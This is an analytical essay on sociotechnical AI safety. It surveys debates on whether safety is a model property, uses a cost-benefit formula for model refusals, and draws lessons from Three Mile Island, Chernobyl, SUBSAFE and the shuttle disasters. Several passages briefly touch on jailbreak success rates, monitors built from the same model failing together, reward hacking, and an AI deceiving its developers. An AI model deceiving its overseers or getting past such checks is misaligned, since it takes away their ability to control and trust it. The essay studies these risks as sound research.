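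Epic, a medical records software company, sold hospitals a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the model seemed accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

In Leveson's terms, the doctor is the controller, starting antibiotics is the control action, and the patient's illness is the process. The feedback consists of examinations, laboratory results and the tool's alerts. If the tool gives no alert for a patient who has sepsis, a doctor who trusts it goes on believing that the patient is all right and gives antibiotics late or not at all. False alerts also make the feedback less useful, because a doctor who has dismissed twenty of them will probably dismiss the next alert, even if it is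 correct.

One of the model's inputs made matters worse: whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is often a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. A test on past records could therefore count the tool as correct for predicting what staff had already worked out. The tool would be least useful for patients nobody was worried about, for whom doctors most need a warning.

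Hospital managers are also controllers, since they decide whether to install the tool and how staff should respond to it. A manager whose only feedback is the developer's accuracy figure will think the ward safer than it is. She could correct this immediately, without changing the model, by counting the sepsis patients for whom the tool gave no alert. Dobbe says a narrow definition hides this kind of remedy. But the antibiotics input was also a mistake in the model, which a specialist could have found by reading the list of inputs. The control loop helps explain how the mistake could harm patients and go unnoticed, but fixing it would still have required somebody who understands models.

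Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He argues that a safety claim means something only for a particular use, and a general-purpose model has no particular use. He also draws on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. A bridge builder is limited by the strength of steel, but a programmer can keep adding features and patches until the only limit is what people can understand. Dobbe regards large models as the extreme case because even their developers do not understand how they work inside.

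The claim that safety belongs to systems and institutions, not models, is too strong. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack is safe in that respect wherever somebody installs it. But fewer safety claims hold in every setting as models become more capable, and Dobbe's own answer to whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe is "in some ways, yes". He suggests that hospitals, power grids and other safety-critical users should often choose simpler models that engineers can analyse, and this advice doesn't depend on the broader claim.

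### An email with nothing wrong in it

Leveson and Dobbe write mostly about accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) makes a similar argument about misuse. Its main example is a phishing email that mentions, say, an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. The text of the email is ordinary, and the harm lies in the attachment. Because the model that writes the email doesn't have access to the attachment, it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

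Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same request can be harmless from one person and harmful from another, and that the model receives the request without knowing its purpose. Because any rule that depends only on the request must treat both people alike, they conclude that training cannot make a model help a marketer and refuse a criminal who asks for the same thing. They extend this argument to propaganda, citing research in which true but misleading stories increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false ones. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise real news for someone who then added the misleading context.

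Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This partly answers a different question, because Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can tell from the model alone that its use will be safe, while O'Keefe asks where to put the safeguards. A safeguard in the model may be worth having even if it does not prove that the model's use will be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor agree to some extent, since they do not call alignment useless and they accept that a model should always refuse to produce child sexual abuse material. They also say their argument is weaker for accidents and reward hacking, which were central to the alignment research programme.

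O'Keefe is right about some types of request, depending on how much harm and good the answers do. If a fraction *h* of the requests of one type are harmful, and answering a harmful one does average damage *D* while answering a harmless one does average good *B*, then refusing them all is better than answering them all whenever *hD* is greater than (1 − *h*)*B*. If one email request in a thousand comes from a phisher, refusal makes sense only if a phishing email does more than 999 times as much damage as an ordinary email does good, and spam filters limit that damage. For advice on making a virus more contagious, *D* could be the damage done by a pandemic, so a company might reasonably refuse even if nearly everyone who asks is an honest biologist. All three premises remain true in that case, because the model still cannot tell who is honest, but the safeguard is worth having anyway.

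Narayanan and Kapoor reason this way themselves in a footnote about intimate images. A model cannot determine whether the person in the picture consented, but they consider it reasonable to refuse all such requests, though not all requests for emails. On biological weapons, they reply that a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering before anyone could be sure it was not assisting terrorists. That is true if the aim is certainty, but a company that only wants to make an attack harder can have its model refuse far fewer requests.

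The argument assumes that a model does not know who is asking, which people can also change. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the text of a request often does not distinguish good uses from bad, and proposes verifying users, for instance by checking that somebody works at a recognised laboratory. The model's answer could then depend on evidence that is hard to fake. Somebody has to run the checks, so the remedy requires both an institution and a change to the AI system. The assumption also weakens as models do more of a job. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a system that would scan social media, write the phishing email, take over the account and hide the traces. Such a model would have plenty of evidence about what its user was doing.

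Their recommendations mostly survive these objections. They want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, because the best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of bad web addresses. They want people to judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. They also want to change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Testers already know that criminals can misuse any model, so they should find out what new abilities a model gives attackers, early enough for others to prepare. They want outsiders to lead this testing.

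Marginal risk can mislead because the baseline changes with each release. If each of ten successive models is 5% more dangerous than the one before, every release looks minor, but the last model is about 63% more dangerous than the starting point. The case for outside testers is the strongest of the four and depends least on the claim about models. A developer that finds a dangerous answer can train the model not to give it and so avoid bad publicity. But a developer would rather not try to build the best hacking tool it can with its model, because if the tool worked, it would have to admit that it is selling something it cannot make safe. Outsiders have biases too, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a few effective altruist funders had paid for much of the early evidence on biological risks.

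### Safety research in other people's hands

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) applies the argument to research itself. He addresses people who hope to find a technical subject that is certain to help humanity, so they can work on it and leave company ethics and geopolitics to others. He thinks no technical subject, including alignment, offers that certainty.

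Each of Critch's examples is a goal of alignment research. An obedient model will help a user build a dangerous successor if asked. Methods for seeing inside a model help developers understand what they are building, and so build faster. A truthful model gives true answers to people with bad plans. Critch adds that companies almost immediately adopt any method of making AI do what they want, because it improves their products, so progress on alignment nearly always speeds up AI development overall. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits this description well.

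Critch argues that every technical advance changes what people can do, that some people will use it to do harm, and that whether it does more good than harm depends on who has it and what pressures they are under. It follows that no advance is guaranteed to help in every society. This claim seems correct but modest, since a researcher can accept it and still believe that her work will help in her own society. Critch asks readers not to treat his post as being for or against any area of research.

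In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger describes one way that good technical work could do harm, which he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is useless. As alignment improves, the system starts doing valuable work while remaining untrustworthy, and companies have a huge incentive to deploy it. If *N* systems are in use and each has a probability *p* of causing a serious accident, the expected number of accidents is *Np*. Research that halves *p* will halve that number if *N* stays the same, but raise it by half if the improvement persuades companies to triple *N*. Nobody can tell which will happen by studying the method alone.

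The effects of institutions also depend on circumstances. A licensing office can keep reckless companies out of the market or protect the largest companies from competition, and a law that works under one government may be abused by the next. If depending on circumstances were a reason to give up technical research, it would also be a reason to give up institutional reform. Critch's argument gives technical researchers a duty to think about who will use their results, which they can do in a separate field or inside a company.

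### A problem with no end date

Stephen Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), draws a much stronger conclusion. He thinks the safety community has spent too much effort on alignment, partly because so many of its members are technical people trained to solve well-defined problems. It should put other work first. His argument has these steps:

1. If AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will control the technology or it will spread. It will probably spread, as earlier technologies did.
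2. Once it has spread, some of the people who control advanced AI will almost certainly be malicious or reckless.
3. Alignment is enough for safety only if those people are responsible and benevolent, and if no catastrophe comes from the combined effects of many systems.
4. So alignment is not enough, and better alignment can even make deliberate misuse more effective.
5. The community should therefore give priority to what governments are able to do, to transparency and accountability, and to preparing for disasters.

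He compares AI with nuclear technology. In his words, "the technical 'nuclear alignment' problem is virtually solved", since reactors produce electricity and bombs destroy cities when their users want them to. People are still in danger of nuclear war, for institutional reasons. The comparison supports his fourth step by illustrating that perfectly obedient technology can be terrible. It does not show that the technical work mattered less, because reactors are dependable only after decades of work by many specialists.

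The nuclear case also complicates his claim about spreading. Nuclear weapons have spread to only nine countries in the more than eighty years since the first one was built. The number of holders matters because, if each independently had a 10% chance of being reckless, the chance of at least one reckless holder would be about 61% among nine and more than 99.9% among a hundred. Limiting that number is largely a job for governments, so this objection weakens Casper's sense that spread is inevitable but supports his priorities.

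Casper thinks there is very little chance that an AI catastrophe will start with people who were following the best safety practices of their time. He bases this on the history of war and engineering disasters. But engineers who use a new technology can follow accepted practice and still fail, as the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did. And if disasters do happen mostly to people who ignore best practice, that is some evidence that best practice works and was worth developing.

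Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, made this last point in the comments on Casper's essay. His example is the biosafety level 4 laboratory, the highest grade of containment, used for the most dangerous germs. He complains that a virology institute in Wuhan studies viruses with pandemic potential at level 2, where precautions are much lighter, but he says this does not make inventing level 4 a waste of time. He would have one group invent such laboratories and make them cheap and easy to use, while another persuades people to use them, a third argues against doing the riskiest research at all, and a fourth tries to stop bioterrorists. The first group is needed because nobody can require a laboratory to use a precaution that has not been invented.

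But inventing the precaution takes both engineering and knowledge of users and institutions, so that knowledge belongs in the first of Byrnes's groups as well as the second. The Edinburgh Futures Institute asks whether anyone could design a safe laboratory for dangerous germs without knowing what kinds of mistakes people make. It also notes that engineers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, without checking that they were accurate on darker skin. During the Covid pandemic, the devices routinely failed to detect dangerously low oxygen in some of the worst-affected groups.

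Byrnes also denies that alignment researchers generally think alignment is enough. He points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from technical alignment to governance, and guesses that 80,000 Hours steers people into governance and outreach about as often as into technical work. Casper replies that he is judging people by their behaviour, and that large parts of the community act as if alignment were enough. He agrees that alignment methods should exist, but objects that frontier companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies. By this point the two disagree about how much more technical work is needed, rather than whether it is necessary in principle.

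Their real disagreement came out when Casper wrote that people are "more likely than not" already good enough at alignment. Byrnes expects future systems to be much harder to align than present ones. He thinks avoiding extinction requires either never building superintelligence, or both developing adequate practices and getting everyone relevant to follow them. On this view, if superintelligence is built, the chance of success is *bc*, where *b* is the probability that adequate practices exist and *c* is the probability that people follow them if they do.

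| Invented starting values | Chance of success | Gain from raising *b* by 0.1 | Gain from raising *c* by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.9, *c* = 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| *b* = 0.1, *c* = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Someone who shares Casper's optimism about alignment should work on institutions, while someone as worried as Byrnes has at least as much reason to work on alignment as on institutions. Because the product is zero if either probability is zero, neither the importance of institutions nor the difficulty of alignment is a reason to work on only one of them. The calculation assumes that both improvements take the same effort and that neither affects the other. If Critch and Krueger are right, progress on *b* can lead companies into a race that lowers *c*, which makes technical work less valuable than it appears in the table.

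Casper also argues that it suits AI companies to describe the danger as technical, because the solution is then for them to build aligned AI and grow rich and powerful in the process. Narayanan and Kapoor make the milder point that it would be convenient for everyone if safety were a property of models, since companies could certify a model and know where their liability ended. The companies' motive is a good reason for somebody else to check whether alignment methods work, though it does not make the companies' view false.

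Another commenter objected to the word "never-ending", arguing that people can solve most coordination failures by being smarter. On this view, if humans manage to build very capable AI and control it, they will soon have far better ways of governing themselves, and today's institutional problems will be obsolete within a few decades. The priority is therefore to get through that period, and much of the work is technical. Casper suspected that this view assumes some small regime will take over, and said that people can easily use such views to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied this assumption and compared the change to what the internet and democracy have already done to governments.

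Greater intelligence would probably help people coordinate when they lack information or good ideas, but it would help less when their interests conflict. Two companies may both prefer to slow down and still race, because neither can be sure that the other would slow down too. Cleverer managers would face the same problem. Capable AI might help the companies check on each other, but only if they agreed to the checks. And if people can shape the outcome for only a few more decades, the institutions of those decades will decide who gives the first very capable systems their instructions. Institutional work may not last for ever, as the reply suggests, but that is a poor reason to postpone it.

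### Upstream and downstream

Several researchers want to combine technical and institutional work. At a workshop described by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, the philosopher Seth Lazar called for combining deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), by safety engineers at the University of York, explains in more detail how that could work. It divides AI safety according to how much anyone knows about a system's eventual use.

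| | Upstream safety | Downstream safety |
|---|---|---|
| What people assess | A general-purpose model, with little reference to its use | A product in the place where people will use it |
| How they look for risk | They test what the model can do | They trace how faults could lead to a hazard |
| How they reduce risk | Further training, filters, monitoring | Backups of different designs, parts built to high standards |
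| When they check | Repeatedly, as the model changes | Above all before approval for use |

The paper illustrates downstream safety with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers should limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the same robot mostly endangers maintenance workers, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. No test of the robot alone would reveal that it needs different precautions in the two places, which is the point Leveson and Dobbe make.

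Engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing where it will go. The international safety standard for car electronics allows this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context", so a general safety claim is not the contradiction that Dobbe's slogan suggests. But such an assessment is hard. One of the York engineers advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the back axle and each front wheel. The engineer found that covering all the possibilities was more complex than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

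Downstream engineers have ideas that upstream researchers could use, such as the common mode failure, in which two safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Suppose a company uses one filter on requests to a model and another on its answers, and each misses 1% of attacks. If the misses are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past both filters. If the company built both filters from the same model and they miss the same attacks, one in 100 gets past both, so the second filter adds no protection. McDermid and colleagues have the same worry about proposals to let a trusted AI judge whether another AI is safe, especially if the two learned from the same data.

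Knowledge should also flow from upstream researchers to engineers. Upstream researchers already study distributional shift, which occurs, for example, when a cleaning robot applies its office habits in a factory. An engineer adapting a self-driving car from France for use in Germany has to check whether the road signs differ in meaning or size, and whether any difference could lead the car onto a dangerous path. She needs the upstream warning to know what to look for, and knowledge of German roads to act on it. McDermid and colleagues would like to turn such general warnings into lists of prompts for engineers to work through, as chemical engineers already do with questions like "what if there is too much flow?" They call this idea speculative and say that it needs research by both communities.

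McDermid and colleagues also compare standards. Downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while attempts to trick language models into breaking their rules can succeed tens of per cent of the time. They do not conclude that the second figure is disastrous, because the harm depends on what the model is doing and what else could prevent it.

They propose organising the work as a layered safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. A developer would supply the argument about the general-purpose model, including its test results. Whoever adapted the model for, say, planning ships' voyages would add arguments about the adapted version and about the whole system, including its crew and backups. A further layer would weigh safety against fairness, privacy and other values.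 A weak argument about the model would undermine the later layers, but most of the case would remain to be made even if that argument were strong.

Regulators would divide the work in a similar way. A maritime agency would deal with AI on ships, since it knows about ships but lacks the legal power and staff to examine risks to the whole economy. A national AI regulator would advise the agency about the models and look for dangers that cross sectors, such as booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. McDermid and colleagues describe upstream safety as a tributary of downstream safety that also "remains a river in its own right", because people use general-purpose models directly, for everything from homework to election propaganda, and many of those uses have no downstream engineer.

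## Nuclear power, submarines and spaceflight

Many of the ideas about safe institutions that AI researchers now use come from industries where one accident can kill a whole crew or make a region uninhabitable. Nuclear operators, the US Navy and NASA each investigated a disaster and then changed their organisations as well as their machines. Their later safety records are some of the best evidence on whether such changes work, though this evidence is weaker than people often suppose.

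### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of a reactor. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped.

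Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers at the company that had built both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

In December 1979 American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to make sure that such warnings reached every plant. INPO also sends teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. It doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the heads of the other companies and with the industry's insurer, which charges badly run plants more. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that competitors put up with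 this because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

INPO cannot close a reactor, and peer pressure has sometimes worked slowly. Its inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but conditions there changed only after the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's directors to replace the senior managers.

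Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to tell how much. The government tightened its rules over the same years, and operators gained experience. Owners also had a financial reason, apart from safety, to prevent shutdowns, because each one costs a great deal in lost electricity sales. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it for comparison.

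In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's teams nor the government's inspectors had caught the hole in the years it took to form.

### Chernobyl and the term "safety culture"

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test in April 1986. Kroll and colleagues recount that the plant had delayed the test for many hours to keep supplying factories with power, and that the late shift that finally ran it did not recognise the danger. Later that year, experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency used the term "safety culture" in their report on the accident, and in 1991 they published a definition. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes a later version, under which an organisation has a strong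 safety culture if safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority.

The first report relied on a Soviet account that mostly blamed the operators. In 1992 the same advisers revised it and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The control rods, which operators insert to stop the reaction, had graphite tips that could briefly speed it up. Soviet designers had known about this effect for several years, but nobody had explained it to the people running the test.

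Kroll and colleagues cite Chernobyl as an accident in which every part worked as intended, and write that investigators found no departure from procedure. The claim about procedure goes too far, because the operators had withdrawn more control rods than the rules allowed. But calling them reckless would also be misleading, because they did not know how much the reactor's safety depended on that rule.

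The term "safety culture" entered nuclear regulation in a report that had the engineering partly wrong, and people who understood reactors corrected it. In the revision, the advisers kept the term and extended it to the designers and regulators who had left a known flaw in place. The Soviet nuclear industry had specialists who could have redesigned the rods, but it did not make the change before the accident.

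### What the Navy changed after the *Thresher*

The nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a test dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst in the engine room, and that the spray had knocked out electrical equipment and stopped the reactor. They thought ice had then blocked the compressed air the crew needed to reach the surface. Shipyard inspectors had recently tried out an ultrasonic test on 145 of the pipe joints and found about 14% of them substandard, but most of the other joints were still untested when the submarine sailed.

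The Navy responded with a programme called SUBSAFE, which covers only the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out or help the crew recover from flooding. For each of these parts, the builders must produce a record, such as a test result or a certificate for the metal, and an engineer's assurance is not enough. The programme also divides authority. A project manager answers for cost and schedule but can choose only among designs that a separate group of engineers has approved, and a third group audits the work. The head of the engineering group told Congress that his group was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements (Sullivan, 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*).

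From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has lost one since, the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. TIME's *Lessons From Tragedy* counts the *Scorpion* as a failure of the SUBSAFE programme, whereas the Navy's engineering command, NAVSEA, points out that no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has ever been lost. The *Scorpion* was not fully certified because the Navy had put off some work to get it back to sea.

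A court of inquiry could not determine why the *Scorpion* sank, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and nobody has since established the cause. Kroll and colleagues nevertheless treat the shortened overhaul as the cause. The case does show that in 1968 the Navy would still send a submarine to sea without the evidence its own programme required.

The fall from 16 losses to one also looks less dramatic on closer inspection. The count depends on whether it includes submarines that sank in shipyards or returned to service after salvage, as Cox (2018) explains in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*. Thirteen of the 16 losses came before the end of 1944, when submarines were far more primitive and many were operating in a war. Only three came between then and SUBSAFE, including the *Thresher*. The Navy started SUBSAFE because of that loss, so counting it makes the years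 before the programme look worse than a fair sample would.

Excluding the *Thresher*, the Navy lost two submarines in the 18 or so years before SUBSAFE and one in the 63 or so years since. If the yearly risk had been constant, the chance of at least two of the three losses falling in the first 18 years would be about 13%. SUBSAFE also does little about the causes of the two earlier losses, which were battery explosions and a collision. The totals alone are therefore weak evidence for the programme. It seems fairer to judge it on accidents in which the protected parts had to work. In 2005 the USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. The collision wrecked its bow and one sailor died, but the inner hull held and the crew brought the submarine home.

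### Challenger and Columbia

NASA is the most useful of these cases because it received the same advice twice. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. The night before, engineers at the booster manufacturer had argued against launching in such cold, but managers overruled them.

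Earlier flights had come back with eroded rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* and the chapter that follows it describe how engineers first treated the erosion as a breach of the design, then as tolerable, and finally as expected. Officials moved the joint to a less serious risk category and closed the problem in their tracking system the month before the launch.

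The commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident recommended a safety office with its own staff and direct authority throughout NASA, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created an office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the projects they were supposed to oversee, which congressional auditors objected to in 1990. During the 1990s NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40%, according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick. Review teams in 1999 and 2002 again reported that the safety staff were not independent enough.

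In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank 81.9 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Foam had come off the same place on about one in ten of the flights with usable pictures, and managers had come to think of it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers thought the images unnecessary. During re-entry, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven crew members.

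The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident" as the foam. NASA officials had told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. But the Board found that safety staff often accepted serious risks without analysis and said little while managers discussed the foam. Formal permission to object had almost no effect, presumably because few people thought objecting would be welcome or would work.

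The Board wanted NASA to set up a technical authority rather than run a campaign to improve attitudes. Headquarters would pay for the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this body could waive a technical requirement, decide what counted as an anomaly, or independently confirm that a shuttle was ready to launch. The Board also wanted headquarters to control the shuttle's whole safety staff. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," one member told Warwick. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* quotes the chairman, Harold Gehman, on the danger of depending on alert managers once "cost and schedule pressures have resumed".

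The same investigation also shows how separate safety teams can fail. The Board found that system safety engineers worked apart from the mainstream engineers and had too little influence on the design. They were distant from the work but also dependent on the programme for money, which is a particularly bad combination. Under the proposed authority, the people who wrote the engineering standards would also have had the power to say no.

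NASA did create technical authorities after *Columbia*, and one launch decision suggests how much power they had. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" for the next launch because of the foam. The head of NASA overruled them because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officers accepted this and did not appeal, and the flight went well. Their dissent was at least recorded and reached the head of the agency, unlike the engineers' worries about *Columbia*. But he was also responsible for getting the shuttle flying again.

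The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before NASA retired it in 2011. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. Even if the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%.

### Can a good organisation prevent such accidents?

Sociologists and political scientists disagree over how well any organisation can prevent accidents. *High-reliability theory* came from researchers at Berkeley who studied why aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants had so few serious accidents in the 1980s. They pointed to constant training, overlapping checks, and a habit of letting the person closest to a problem act on it. On an aircraft carrier, for instance, even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing.

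The sociologist Charles Perrow had taken a darker view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying Three Mile Island. His *normal-accident theory* concerns technologies whose parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee, and in which events follow one another too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that such technologies will sometimes have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, although they may be rare. He thought society should give up nuclear power.

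If high-reliability theory is right, two companies that run the same kind of reactor can have very different accident rates, and adding another safety check usually helps. If Perrow is right, the choice of technology matters more than the quality of management, and another check can itself cause an accident. His example was the Fermi reactor near Detroit. Its designers added metal plates as a late safety measure, and in 1966 one came loose, blocked the coolant, and caused part of the core to melt.

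Both theories are hard to refute. Supporters of high-reliability theory can always say that an organisation that had an accident was not a high-reliability organisation after all, and supporters of normal accident theory can say that a plant with a clean record has not run for long enough. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used ideas from both and thought neither quite fitted. Foam hitting a wing is easy to understand, and NASA had 22 years of warnings about it. Perrow himself did not count *Challenger* or Chernobyl as normal accidents, because he thought ordinary bad management explained them. So in most of the disasters that people cite most often to show that complex systems fail in unforeseeable ways, somebody foresaw the failure but could not get others to act.

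Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson, who takes a position between the two camps. She holds that an extra control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Removing the hazard is even better because it makes the system both safer and simpler.

An extra check that does no harm may still add little if it fails in the same cases as the first, as two filters built from the same model can. Time pressure can also make checks fail together. Suppose two teams inspect every launch for faults. Each team normally misses 10% of them, but in the 5% of launches that managers make under heavy pressure, both teams hurry and each misses 80%. Assume also that faults are equally common in all launches and that, within each kind of launch, the two teams' misses are independent.

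Each team's average miss rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 80%, or 13.5%. Someone who knew only this average and assumed the checks were independent would expect both teams to miss 13.5% of 13.5%, or 1.8%, of faults. The true figure is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 64%, or 4.15%. More than three-quarters of the faults that both teams miss are in the few launches made under pressure.

| Arrangement | Faults that every check misses |
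|---|---|
| Two independent checks, each missing 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Two checks that both suffer under pressure | 4.15% |
| Three checks that all suffer under pressure | 2.7% |
| Two checks, one of which never suffers under pressure | 1.35% |

Protecting one team from the pressure does more good than hiring a third team that would also hurry. This is a good argument for paying the checkers from a separate budget, as the Board recommended. But separate funding does not prevent every way that checks can fail together. NASA's safety staff and its managers both believed that foam was harmless, and people paid from different budgets can still share a mistaken belief.

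### Can anyone measure a safety culture?

Disasters are too rare for researchers to test statistically whether culture prevents them, so psychologists study ordinary workplace injuries instead. They measure *safety climate* by asking workers, for instance, whether their supervisor still cares about the rules when a job is running late.

*Safety Climate and Injuries*, a 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues, combined the results of many such studies and found a correlation of about −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its later injuries. Organisations with a better climate tended to have fewer injuries, but climate accounted for only about 6% of the variation in injuries between organisations. The correlation between earlier injuries and later climate was slightly stronger, at about −0.29. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt rate their employer's attention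 to safety lower, so at least part of the correlation comes from accidents worsening the climate.

An earlier meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues, *Workplace Safety*, found a stronger link, of about −0.39, when researchers averaged the answers of a whole work group, compared with about −0.14 for the perceptions of individual workers. The difference makes some sense if the culture belongs to the group, and averaging also removes some of the noise in individual answers.

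Much of this research relies on self-reports. In many studies the same workers describe both the safety climate and their own accidents, so those in a bad mood may answer both sets of questions more negatively and create a spurious correlation. Workers who fear punishment may also hide their injuries, which could obscure a real correlation.

It is also doubtful that a company prevents explosions by preventing falls and cut fingers. On the day in 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig blew up in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people, managers were visiting it partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. The survey evidence supports a link between safety climate and everyday accidents, but nobody has shown that a good survey score makes a catastrophe unlikely.

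### How AI researchers use these lessons

By 2023 some AI safety researchers were recommending that AI companies copy high-reliability organisations. They wanted each company to have a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that reported directly to the board of directors. They also argued that *Challenger* and Chernobyl showed that accidents can happen without commercial competition, so ending the race between AI companies would not be enough to prevent them. However, both disasters involved pressure to deliver from governments and production schedules.

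Wasil and colleagues went on to propose that the developer of a high-risk AI system should have to prove to a regulator that the risks are low enough, as the operator of a nuclear plant does. They call this *affirmative safety*. For illustration, they suggest a limit of one in 100,000 on the chance of a major disaster involving biological weapons made with AI, but don't specify a time period. The evidence would include tests of the model's behavior, research into its internal workings, records of its training, and evidence about the company's safety culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends experts to nuclear plants to watch operations, interview staff and examine past decisions, and independent assessors could do something similar at an AI company.

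Such a visit could be well worth making, because assessors might discover that engineers no longer bother to report faults, and the company could then act on it. But safety climate is only loosely related even to common injuries, so a culture score could do little to show that a risk is one in 100,000 rather than one in 1,000. It is probably best to treat a bad score as a reason to refuse permission, and a good score as only a small part of the case for granting it.

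Kroll and colleagues take their lessons directly from disasters. They list six habits that they think AI companies share with organisations that had catastrophes:

- underestimating risks, especially those that come from several parts acting together
- rewarding people for growth and speed
- working in a permanent rush
- discouraging bad news
- assuming that safe parts make a safe system
- leaving users or operators to take the blame

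Their example of discouraging bad news is Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. The bank's risk department was a separate team with the right expertise. About two and a half years before the collapse, it tested its own models and found that a rise in interest rates could do serious damage. It responded by changing the model's assumptions so that the problem no longer appeared in the calculations.

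These habits are plausible causes of accidents, but a list drawn from disasters cannot show how dangerous they are. Many companies rush, reward growth and dislike bad news without having a catastrophe. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare accident rates at similar organisations with and without these habits.

The biggest difference between these industries and AI is that somebody in each industry understood the physics of the hazard. The Navy knows how much pressure a steel hull can bear, and rocket engineers knew that rubber stiffens in the cold. After *Columbia* broke up, NASA staff still doubted that foam could break a wing, so investigators fired a piece weighing less than a kilogram at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

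Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. American regulators expect a reactor design to damage its core less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have had at least five meltdowns in roughly 20,000 years of combined operation, or about one every 4,000 years. People can compare the two figures and argue about the gap, though it does not prove the estimates wrong because the world's reactors include older and foreign designs. Nobody can yet use the failure rates of an AI system's parts to calculate the chance that it will deceive its developers.

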